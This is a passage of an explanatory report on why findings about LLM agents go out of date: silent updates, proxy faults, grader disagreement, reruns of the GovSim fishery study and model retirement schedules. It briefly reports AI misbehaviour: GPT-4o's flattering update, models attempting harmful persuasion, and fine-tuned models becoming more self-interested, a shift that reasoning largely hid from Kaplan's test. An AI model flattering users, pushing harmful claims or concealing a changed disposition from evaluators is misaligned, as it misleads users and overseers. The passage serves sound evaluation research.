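| GPT-4o | programming interface | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | programming interface | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI offers both aliases so that outsiders can evaluate the models in ChatGPT, yet GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was about 70 per cent higher through the programming interface than in ChatGPT. Possible reasons include a different system prompt, safety filters or access to tools. A finding about GPT-4o's harmful behaviour from the programming interface would therefore have been wrong about ChatGPT even on the day of the test.

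Of the two aliases Kirgis and colleagues tested, one reversed its behaviour within two months and the other stayed about the same. A researcher who uses an alias therefore cannot tell in advance whether its behaviour will change. This is a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that testing models for safety and policy is "practically for naught" because the deployed model can differ the next day.

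### An effect that fell to exactly zero

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that a dated model snapshot changed, although a snapshot should be less likely to change than an alias. In Liu's experiment, an agent answers tasks in one of 11 styles. A second model judges each answer against a fixed baseline, and the agent raises the weight of a style that wins and lowers the weight of one that loses. Liu measures how strongly the weights learned on text tasks still affect the agent after it moves on to visual tasks. This "coupling" is 0 if the earlier training makes no difference and 1 if the difference is as large as the weights themselves.

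With GPT-4o as the judge, eight runs in May 2026 gave coupling values between 0.74 and 1.74, averaging 1.18. Eight runs in June all gave exactly zero. Both batches used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 through api2d, a third-party proxy. Liu calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation" and concludes that such measurements stay valid for only weeks.

The difference between the two batches is far too large to be chance, but a significance test cannot identify its cause. The exact zeros in all eight June runs point to a technical fault. The agent picks its styles at random, so even a judge that chose at random would leave different weights after each run. Liu reports a concentration of 0.716 for a random baseline, on a scale where equal weights score zero. If GPT-4o had merely lost its preferences, the June values should have varied. They would all be exactly zero if the weights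 never moved, for example because the calls failed and the program skipped the updates.

Results from the other judges fit this explanation, since runs showed either the full effect or none. With Alibaba's qwen-plus, the coupling was exactly zero in 25 of 30 runs. The low overall average, 0.187, implies that the other five averaged about 1.1, close to the values in the successful batches. With DeepSeek's model, 29 of 30 runs were zero, and the average implies a value of about 1.0 for the remaining one. In a separate accuracy test, Liu excluded a result of zero from GPT-4o as a "data artifact".

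On June 27, Liu called the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned in all ten runs of a comparison between two ways of updating the weights. A silent update could explain both the zeros and the recovery only if OpenAI had reversed it or the two services had reached different models. A fault at the proxy or in the program is an explanation that requires fewer assumptions. Liu describes the later run as a replication on the official interface, but writes in the paper's limitations section that nobody attempted one.

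### Finding the cause of a change

A researcher has to rule out causes elsewhere in the experiment, each with a different check, before attributing a change in results to the developer.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Calls fail, or the program misreads the replies | Save every raw reply and count the errors |
| A reseller or proxy alters requests or uses another model | Send the same prompts through the developer's endpoint on the same day |
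| The model that grades the answers has changed | Have the current grader score stored answers from the first test |
| The experiment's own program has changed | Run a stored open-weight model through it on both dates |
| Chance | Run the test twice on each date |

GPT-4o served as a partial control for Kirgis and colleagues because it went through the same experiment and did not change. Liu could access the same snapshot through a second service, but used it only after the zeros had appeared. Running one batch through both services in June would have shown whether the proxy was at fault.

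Grading needs its own check because graders can disagree about identical text. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models try to persuade people of harmful claims. Five grading models read the same GPT-4o conversations on the most harmful topics and classed between 56 and 65 per cent of them as attempts. A team that switched graders between two dates could therefore measure a change of up to nine percentage points in a model that had not changed. Liu reports that a method by Li (2026) correctly distinguished changes in the tested system from changes in the grader in all 240 cases. Game studies usually avoid this problem because a program calculates the catches and payoffs.

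A paper also has to name the model version that produced a result so that others can repeat the test. The main comparison in Kowal and colleagues lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as a single model, but a footnote points to a separate analysis of its versions.

The best evidence of an update is confirmation from the provider. Kirgis and colleagues recount that an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users so much that many complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Anyone who studied ChatGPT that week would have described a model that was gone by the time they wrote up the results. Later that year, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Researchers who called GPT-4o through the programming interface had no sign that the same switching happened there, and no way to test for it at scale.

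### Detecting a change from outside

The simplest way to monitor a model is to send it the same set of prompts at regular intervals. For an agent game, each prompt would describe one situation, such as a lake with 60 tons of fish after a month of overfishing. Responses to fixed situations are easier to compare than whole games, whose histories soon diverge. The prompts should cover several histories, because a new version may react differently to a crowded bar even if average attendance stays the same.

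If the interface returns token probabilities, researchers can track these instead of the model's choices. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model's probability of cooperating falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Each sampled answer is only "cooperate" or "defect", so researchers would need hundreds of answers to detect the change. With the probability itself they would need only a few calls, because rounding differences usually change it by much less than 0.10.

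This method still requires many complete samples from agents that reason before they answer. It can also be too sensitive, because new chips or software may shift the probabilities slightly without any effect that matters in a game. An alarm should therefore depend on the size of the shift.

To test whether two endpoints serve the same model, a researcher can send both the same prompts and compare the answers with a permutation test. The researcher calculates the difference between the two sets of answers, for example in their cooperation rates. A program then randomly reassigns the answers to two new sets and recalculates the difference, thousands of times. If the endpoints behave identically, the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. The test flags a difference between the endpoints if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles produce one at least as large as the real one. If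 decisions within a round or game depend on each other, the program has to keep that whole round or game together when it shuffles. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on testing whether endpoints serve the same model, *Model Equality Testing* by Gao, Liang and Guestrin.

With a threshold of 5 per cent, about one test in twenty of an unchanged model raises a false alarm, so weekly tests over a year have a 93 per cent chance of raising at least one (1 − 0.95^52). A threshold of 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to about 5 per cent, but the test then needs more data to detect a real change. Keeping the looser threshold and repeating the test with fresh answers after every alarm needs less data.

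Even a reliable test for changes can establish only that something about the endpoint has changed. The cause could be the model, the system prompt or the serving software, and outsiders may be unable to tell which. This is a smaller problem for judging whether a finding still holds, because that depends on how much the agents' behaviour has changed.

### A test with a measured error

Most reports of changed behaviour do not state how large a change the test could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) proposes a method that does. It treats a set of questions like a laboratory scale, which must give the same reading when it weighs the same object twice and the correct reading for a known weight.

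Kaplan used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The main set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, asked about self-interest, for example whether the model would decline resources its task did not require. Another model classified the answers, and the score is the share in which the tested model declined.

The first step is a null test, where the same model answers all the questions twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the expected false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

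In the second step, Kaplan trained copies of each model further on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that gave subtly harmful advice from none to all. A working test should detect the larger shares and show how small a share it can detect. An earlier version of the test, which averaged over seven kinds of behaviour, showed no clear change even when all the answers were harmful, although self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points.

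In the third step, a researcher who finds no difference reports the range in which the true difference could still lie. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score after training on 75 per cent harmful advice was within 3 points of its score after training on correct advice only. Llama's scores varied more, and with the same 30 questions Kaplan could not rule out a 5-point change between the original Llama and the copy trained only on correct advice.

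That small difference in Qwen was misleading. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning and asked the same questions, the harmful training had a large effect. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice only. Negative values mean the model was more self-interested.

| Share of harmful training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
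|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75 per cent dose, the shift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence, the shift was about 15 points with either filler, compared with 23 points with nothing before the answer. The difference between the filler and no-filler results is uncertain.

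One possible reason is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the developer's original training more influence over the answer. A smaller part of the effect arises because the model gave the desired answer about 95 per cent of the time with reasoning on, which left little room for differences at the top of the scale.

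Affonso found that switching on reasoning hardly affected cooperation in two models, but an update could make the two settings differ more. Repeated tests that use only one setting would miss that difference, and customers who switch off reasoning to save money would get agents that behave differently from those with reasoning on.

Kaplan did not test closed models or provider updates, so it is an open question whether ordinary updates go undetected in this way. The method is also harder to apply to a closed model. Kaplan could run the old and new versions side by side on one server, which mattered because readings of the same model varied by up to 3 points between server instances. After a silent update, the old version is no longer available, so a researcher has to run the null test on the first day, preferably in several sessions, and keep all the answers for later comparison.

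### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose one version of a model cooperates 50 per cent of the time and the next 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent decisions needed from each version is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two cooperation rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Together they make 2.8, which is why Kaplan gives the smallest reliably detectable change as 2.8 standard errors. For rates of 50 and 40 per cent, the formula gives about 390 decisions per version.

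Decisions within one game are not independent. If each game has *m* rounds and any two decisions in it have correlation *ρ*, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten rounds and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The table counts only one player's decisions in each game.

| Cooperation rates | Independent decisions per version | Decisions in ten-round games | Games per version |
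|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 93 | 512 | 52 |
| 50% and 40% | 388 | 2,134 | 214 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,565 | 8,608 | 861 |

The correlation of 0.5 is assumed, but it is not extreme. Kaplan found that asking the same question in six wordings made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of up to 0.4. A researcher who treated all 388 decisions from 39 games as independent would have much less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point change. The error bars would also be too narrow, so false alarms would be more common.

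Comparing only the opening moves takes about 390 calls per version instead of more than 2,100, but it misses any change in how the agents retaliate or how they behave in the last round.

The reaction to crowding in the bar problem is harder to measure. In the earlier example, a moderate reaction means a 52 per cent chance of going after a crowded night, and a strong reaction means a 48 per cent chance. To tell the two apart, a test needs about 2,450 independent answers to that one situation from each version.

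If the sample is small, failing to find a difference between versions is weak evidence that a finding still holds. Suppose both versions cooperate in exactly 50 of 100 independent decisions. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so a reader who can accept an error of ten points still does not know whether the old figure is accurate enough. With 390 decisions per version and the same 50 per cent cooperation rate, the interval would run from about −6 to +6 points.

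Monitoring survival rates in the fishery takes especially large amounts of computation, because a whole run yields only one result, survival or collapse. With five runs per scenario, as in GovSim, a comparison of two versions could reliably detect almost no change smaller than a complete reversal. A team would need about 390 runs per version to distinguish a survival rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent, or about 265 million input tokens at the run length that Piatti and colleagues reported.

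The size of the catch gives more information per call. If first-month catches vary between agents with a standard deviation of 2 tons, about 63 independent answers per version would be enough to detect a shift of one ton, such as the increase from 10 tons to 11 that eventually empties a full lake.

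## Attempts to reproduce published studies

At least three teams have rerun GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in the same lake. They largely confirmed which 2024 models could keep the fish population alive for a year. The study's broader conclusion, that only the most powerful models succeed, no longer holds, because much smaller models have since succeeded.

### What the 2024 study found

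In GovSim's two other scenarios, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. Both scenarios use the same arithmetic as the fishery. Piatti and colleagues say they tested 15 models, but their tables list 16. Each model played each scenario five times at temperature 0, with a different random seed each time. The table shows the runs that lasted all twelve months. The 11 models it leaves out never lasted that long in any scenario.

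| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 (20.0%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

The paper's best-known figure, a highest survival rate "below 54%", is GPT-4o's result over all three scenarios. GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus by one run and GPT-4-turbo by two, so chance could easily have changed the order at the top. The choice of scenario made a larger difference. GPT-4-turbo survived every run in the fishery, but all its pasture runs collapsed in the second month. A team that tested only the pasture would have concluded that Opus was the best model and that GPT-4-turbo always failed.

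The study also found that weak models could sustain the resource if the program added one sentence telling each agent how much everyone could take before the resource would shrink. Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In the fishery, it raised Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral from no surviving runs to five out of five, so the finding that weak models fail applies only to the standard prompt.

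### A rerun of the fishery nine months later

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) had to repair the published code, which no longer ran because some of the software it relied on was outdated and the configuration files were faulty. The original team later fixed the configuration files too. With about 70 hours of computing time, Curvo and colleagues tested only the fishery, with eight of the original models and three runs per setup. They called the same dated snapshots of the three GPT models as the original study, at January 2025 prices.

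GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived every run and the other six models survived none, as in the original fishery. GPT-4o's survival rate of 100 per cent is compatible with the published 53.3 per cent, which pools results from the fishery, the pasture and the river. The original GPT-4o agents failed to survive only in pasture and river runs, which Curvo and colleagues did not repeat.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of the eight models had survived either all of its fishery runs or none of them in 2024. Curvo and colleagues left out the three models with mixed results, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-110B, for which a second sample would have been most informative. They omitted the Claude models because of price and Qwen-110B because of size. Three runs of Opus would have cost about 60 dollars at the original study's estimate, but they would have been weak evidence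 too, because a model that survives 60 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of surviving three runs in a row.

Total gain is the average number of tons each agent catches over a whole run. It shows differences that the survival rate does not show. Its maximum is 120, or 10 tons a month for twelve months. In the table, "with limit" means that the program gave the agents the size of the safe catch. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

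| Model and prompt | Survived, 2024 | Survived, 2025 | Total gain, 2024 | Total gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, standard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 108.8 (7.9) | 120.0 (0.0) |
| GPT-4o, standard | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 71.4 (7.7) | 71.3 (0.6) |
| GPT-4o, with limit | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 117.2 (6.3) | 115.9 (0.3) |
| GPT-3.5, with limit | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 41.9 (18.0) | 88.7 (0.9) |
| Llama-3-8B, with limit | 1 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 61.6 (25.2) | 66.1 (10.0) |

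GPT-4o's results match almost exactly. Its agents caught about 6 tons a month in both studies, well below the safe limit, so the fish stock survived. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught about 9 tons a month in 2024 and exactly 10 in the rerun. Given the original mean and standard deviation, at most one of the five original runs can have reached a total catch of 120 tons, whereas all three later runs did. The survival rate doesn't show this change because 9 and 10 tons a month are both safe.

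The largest differences are in the runs where the agents knew the limit. GPT-3.5's average catch more than doubled, although Curvo and colleagues describe their results with this prompt as within the original's margin of error. Llama-3-8B went from one surviving run in five to three in three. With a closed model, a silent update might have seemed a likely explanation for that jump, but both teams list the same downloadable file for Llama-3-8B, so no provider can have updated it between the studies. The change must come from chance, the random seeds, the repaired code, or the software and chips that ran the model. If the true survival rate was the same in both studies, four survivals in eight runs would be split this way about 7 per cent of the time.

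These comparisons are limited because the rerun lists a single random seed, 42, among its fixed settings, while the original study used five. If all three runs of each model used that seed, they were close to repeats of one run. That would explain why their results varied so little, and it would mean the three survivals are not much stronger evidence than one.

The rerun's figures for total gain also have a problem. Llama-2-13B's groups collapsed in the first month, yet their average gain in the rerun is 32.7 tons per agent. Five agents would have had to take about 163 tons from a lake that held 100. The program may have recorded what the agents asked for instead of what they received, or calculated the average differently. The gains for surviving groups are all possible, but part of GPT-3.5's increase could still come from how the program recorded or calculated gain.

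### One weak model in a strong group

Curvo and colleagues also tested models that were not in the original study. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, survived every fishery run with an average gain of 119.4 tons. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the fishery collapsed in the first month of every run because each agent took 20 tons, exactly a fifth of the lake. When the program gave the agents the limit, they took the ideal amount in all twelve months.

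They then put different models in the same group, which is closer to how agents from different developers would meet in practice. The method section lists five runs for new experiments, but the reported survival rates and a note in the appendix suggest three runs per group.

| Group | Runs survived | Average months survived | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 | 32.3 |
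| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 | 23.6 |

When each model played only with copies of itself, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 both survived every run, and their gains differed by less than one ton. When the group included one GPT-4o-mini agent, DeepSeek-V3's groups still lasted the year, but GPT-4-turbo's collapsed after about four months.

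The agents in the GPT-4-turbo groups may have identified the right catch for a full lake but failed to reduce it when the stock fell. If four agents take 10 tons in the first month and the fifth takes 20, the remaining 40 tons grow back to 80, so the group can now take only 40 tons a month, or 8 each, without shrinking the stock further. If everyone goes back to 10 tons, the lake holds 60 tons at the start of the third month and 20 at the start of the fourth, when it runs out. The average gain would be 36 tons per agent, close to the 32.3 that the GPT-4-turbo groups achieved.

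DeepSeek-V3's groups caught an average of 8 tons per agent per month. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues print, its agents object to the 20-ton catch and propose a limit of 10 tons each. The five agents then took 46 tons in the second month, still more than the lake could replace, so the group must have cut back further later. A group made up only of copies that always take 10 tons never has to make this adjustment, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it would.

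Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can lead weaker ones to cooperate, and that mixing large and small models could save computing power. The GPT-4o-mini agent reduced its catch after the others spoke to it. But only 4 of the 15 mixed runs survived, and in groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish were usually gone before a conversation could help. The original study also found a related weakness in GPT-4o. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four established agents, survival over the three scenarios fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15.

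The mixed groups are the most important part of the rerun for understanding how deployed agents behave, even though three runs per group is very few. A finding from five copies of one model may be correct and repeatable but not hold for a group in which one member is a different model.

### Smaller and newer models

Two more teams tested newer models trained to reason before answering. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original findings on model size. They also found that reasoning-trained models did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computing power. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, disputed the claim that small models fail. Their main counterexample is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters that was trained on the outputs of a larger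 reasoning model. It reached a sustainable equilibrium, whereas Llama-3-70B, five times its size, had emptied the lake in the first month of every 2024 run.

In the original study, Piatti and colleagues also tested each model separately on the skills the game requires, and the results may explain why this happened. A model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long its groups survived. In 2024 mostly large models had this skill, so success appeared to depend on size. Once developers had trained small models to work through such calculations, the link between size and survival weakened. The finding about skill may well stay valid longer than the finding about size, but it rests on a correlation across a small number of models.

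Results from 2025 and 2026 models are harder to compare because the games have changed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a version of the fishery in which agents can write laws and vote on them. The table shows the control condition, which has no laws and a lake that can feed everyone. Each model played five runs without extended reasoning.

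| Model | Lake lasted 12 rounds | Lake lasted and no agent starved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These agents need 7 tons each per round, and one that runs short and has no savings left drops out for good. The lake can therefore survive after most of the agents have dropped out. Mistral Large 3 kept the lake alive in every run, but on average fewer than two of its five agents were still fishing at the end. The rule also gives the agents a safe catch to choose, because five catches of 7 tons make 35, which is below the safe limit of 50. GPT-5.4 Mini's scores match those of a group in which every agent takes exactly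 7 tons in every round. We cannot tell from this how it would have behaved in the original game, whose instructions give no such number.

Even so, more powerful models did not always do better in Rehm's results. The smaller Qwen model did at least as well as the larger one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake after fewer than three rounds on average. Haiku's failure also depended on the setup, since its groups avoided emptying the lake in four of five runs once they could pass laws.

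*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a related game with four agents. When all four had equal power, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o3 survived all five runs, but o4-mini, another reasoning model, survived only two. GPT-4o-mini's success here is consistent with its collapse in the fishery, because this game's payoffs reward restraint directly. An agent that takes 3 dollars from the pool earns 1 dollar but loses 75 cents from its share of what remains, for a net gain of 25 cents. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of every ton it catches and loses nothing until later months.

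Borah then let one agent act last and take as much as it liked. Groups of GPT-4o agents still survived all five runs, while groups of GPT-5 or GPT-4o-mini agents survived none. GPT-5, OpenAI's newer model, thus did much worse than GPT-4o in this version of the game, although the two had tied when the agents had equal power.

The claim that all but the most powerful models fail was accurate for the models of early 2024 under the standard prompt, and reruns have supported the part about the fishery. The claim stopped being true of language models in general within about two years. The opposite rule, that current models succeed, would also be wrong, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and o4-mini failed in games where smaller or older models did well.

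### Results that held while their explanation changed

The effect of telling agents the safe limit has held up better than the ranking of models. Curvo and colleagues found that this information helped most of the models that had failed without it, and Silverio et al. confirmed the improvement with newer models. But Silverio et al. also tested other kinds of moral and social reasoning, and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. They attribute most of the improvement to the numbers and little to the principle of universalization. The original study's practical advice therefore still works, but the evidence that moral reasoning makes agents cooperate is now weaker.

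The benefit may also shrink as models improve. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 already fished at or near the ideal level in the 2025 rerun, so the added sentence could hardly help them. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models gained a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

Curvo and colleagues also turned the fishery into a shared house where trash accumulates and the agents must take it out. Several models that had emptied the lake, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, kept the house liveable for all twelve months. Curvo and colleagues connect this to loss aversion, the tendency to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents divide whatever they see by five, which would empty a lake and clear a house without any concern for losses. A test to separate the two explanations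 would make an equal split harmful in both scenarios or safe in both.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia et al., 2025) repeated a study in which agents with different interests negotiate. It confirmed the original findings using GPT-4o Mini and open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It also added a condition without communication, and in many scenarios a single agent did about as well as a group that negotiated. Good scores in this game are therefore weak evidence that the agents negotiate well. Rerunning the original experiment could not have revealed this, because it did not include the condition without communication.

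### When a rerun is impossible

GovSim was a favourable case for reproduction because its code was public, the paper listed the exact name of every model, and OpenAI still offered the snapshots nine months later. In March 2023, by contrast, OpenAI announced that within days it would end access to Codex, its early model for writing code, although many published papers depended on it. After researchers protested, the company agreed to keep Codex available to them through an application programme. The episode was an early sign that one company's decision could make a whole group of studies impossible to reproduce.

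Missing materials can stop a rerun even when the model is still available. Angermeir and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat software-engineering studies that had used OpenAI's commercial models and published their research materials. Most of the studies were too incomplete to run, and none of the rest reproduced fully. Software engineering differs from agent games, so this failure rate is only weak evidence about games. But Curvo and colleagues met the same obstacle when GovSim's setup files failed after less than a year, and they could overcome it only because the rest of the code was available.

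Cost also limits which findings get retested. Curvo and colleagues paid for the commercial models themselves, at about $6.60 per run for GPT-4-turbo and $2.40 for GPT-4o. The original study had already left Claude 3 Opus out of its universalization test because of the price. Anthropic has since retired that model, which makes it harder for outsiders to do the missing runs.

### Open-weight or closed models

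Some researchers conclude that studies should use open-weight models wherever possible. A result that nobody can check is a weak basis for further work, and only a downloadable model guarantees that a later team can test the same model. Open weights also let researchers read token probabilities, keep the numerical operations the same between runs, and run many repetitions at a known cost. Critics usually reply that many deployed agents run on closed models, so a perfectly repeatable study of a model that few people use may describe current agents less well than an unrepeatable study of a popular one.

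If Piatti and colleagues had tested only open-weight models in GovSim in 2024, their best survival rate would have been Qwen-110B's 20 per cent. No model would have reliably kept the fishery alive, and they would have missed the study's most interesting result. By January 2025, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 was doing as well in the fishery as GPT-4-turbo, so a study with the same restriction would have missed much less.

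Some open-weight models are still hard to rerun. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, was too large for Curvo and colleagues' hardware, so they called it through the developer's endpoint under the undated alias "deepseek-chat". They made clear which downloadable model they meant, but a later team that called the alias without reading their footnote could get a different model.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. Open-weight models are better for finding out whether an experiment repeats and why agents behave as they do. Any study that makes claims about the agents people use has to include closed models. A study can do both by running its main experiment on widely used closed models and repeating a smaller version on an open-weight one. Researchers can then check the method for years, even after the closed models are gone. They can still only infer how the closed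 models behave from the open-weight one, and the mixed groups show how risky that can be even for models with nearly identical scores.

### What researchers can preserve

Four kinds of record each keep a different part of an experiment.

| Record | What a later team can do with it | What it cannot provide |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Put new questions to the same model and rerun the whole game | The original chips and software, unless the team keeps those too |
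| Dated snapshot | Call the same named version of a closed model | Guaranteed access after the provider retires it, or proof that the serving system is unchanged |
| Full transcripts | Recalculate every statistic and read what the agents wrote | The model's answer to a prompt that nobody sent |
| Open-weight control | Detect changes caused by the code, the settings or the machines | Evidence that a closed model stayed the same |

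A record of stored weights has to identify the exact file. Both GovSim studies list Llama-3-70B, but Piatti and colleagues used a version compressed to fit on smaller hardware, while the 2025 team used the uncompressed one. The groups collapsed after one month in the first study and after two in the second. Because the files differed, nobody can tell whether the compression, the code or chance caused the difference.

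Transcripts take little space to store and would have resolved several of the puzzles above. A reader with every month's requests and catches could recalculate the impossible gains for Llama-2-13B in minutes, and could check whether GPT-4-turbo's agents went back to 10 tons after their neighbour had overfished. Transcripts also remain available after the model is withdrawn, although they cannot show how it would have responded if, for example, the neighbour had taken 15 tons instead of 20.

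An open-weight control needs the same weights file and enough repetitions on both dates. Llama-3-8B was an unplanned control in the GovSim rerun. It went from surviving one run in five to surviving three in three, so some of the changes in the GPT models' results may also have causes other than what OpenAI did. With 20 or 30 Llama runs on each date, the comparison could have shown whether the repaired code had changed the game.

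Papers should also report details that may seem minor, because a later team needs them to repeat the study. Besides the full model name, these are the endpoint, the dates of the calls, the settings, the random seeds, the result of each run and the code that calculates each measure. Rehm's release includes the seeds, the scripts that compute the outcomes and a record of each run. These details are needed even when the temperature is set to 0, because some randomness remains. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, but two years later Borah still gave determinism as the reason for using temperature 0.

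These records don't show whether a finding still holds for current models. A team with the weights, the transcripts and working code could reproduce the 2024 fishery simulation perfectly and still not know how today's agents would behave in it.

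## How soon the tested models leave use

A published cooperation rate describes the agents in use only while people still run the tested model or one that behaves like it. Developers announce when they will remove a model from their own APIs, so those dates are easy to find. Most users may have switched to other models long before then, but there is much less public data on when users switch.

### Lifetimes in the developers' interfaces

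The table covers ten models from the studies discussed above. It draws on the retirement lists of OpenAI and Anthropic and on Google's *Gemini deprecations* and release notes. The starting date is the one in the snapshot's name or, for Google's models, the release date.

| Model | Starting date | Notice | Removal | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 13, 2023 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
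| GPT-4o, first snapshot | May 13, 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 29 months |
| GPT-4o Mini | July 18, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 30 months |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | April 14, 2025 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 Mini | August 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
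| Claude 3 Haiku | March 7, 2024 | February 19, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 18, 2025 | February 26, 2026 | March 9, 2026 | under 4 months |

The median model lifetime is just under 22 months, but a model's age is a poor guide to how long it will last. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo after 15 months, while the GPT-4 snapshot from the same month lasted 40 months.

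Newer models appear to be retired sooner after release, but retirement lists exaggerate the trend. A model released in late 2025 is already listed only if its developer is retiring it early. Models from the same months that will last three years have no removal date yet, so they are missing from the table. OpenAI's Mini line is better evidence because all three versions that Affonso compared now have removal dates. Their lifetimes fall from 30 months to 21 and then 16, though this is one product line from one developer.

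Notice periods have become shorter too. Anthropic gave more than six months' notice for Claude 3 Opus, but about two months for every Claude model whose retirement it announced between January and September 2026, close to its stated minimum of 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, yet it gave three months for GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. Academic peer review can take longer than two or three months, so a model may be gone before a reviewer asks for more runs.

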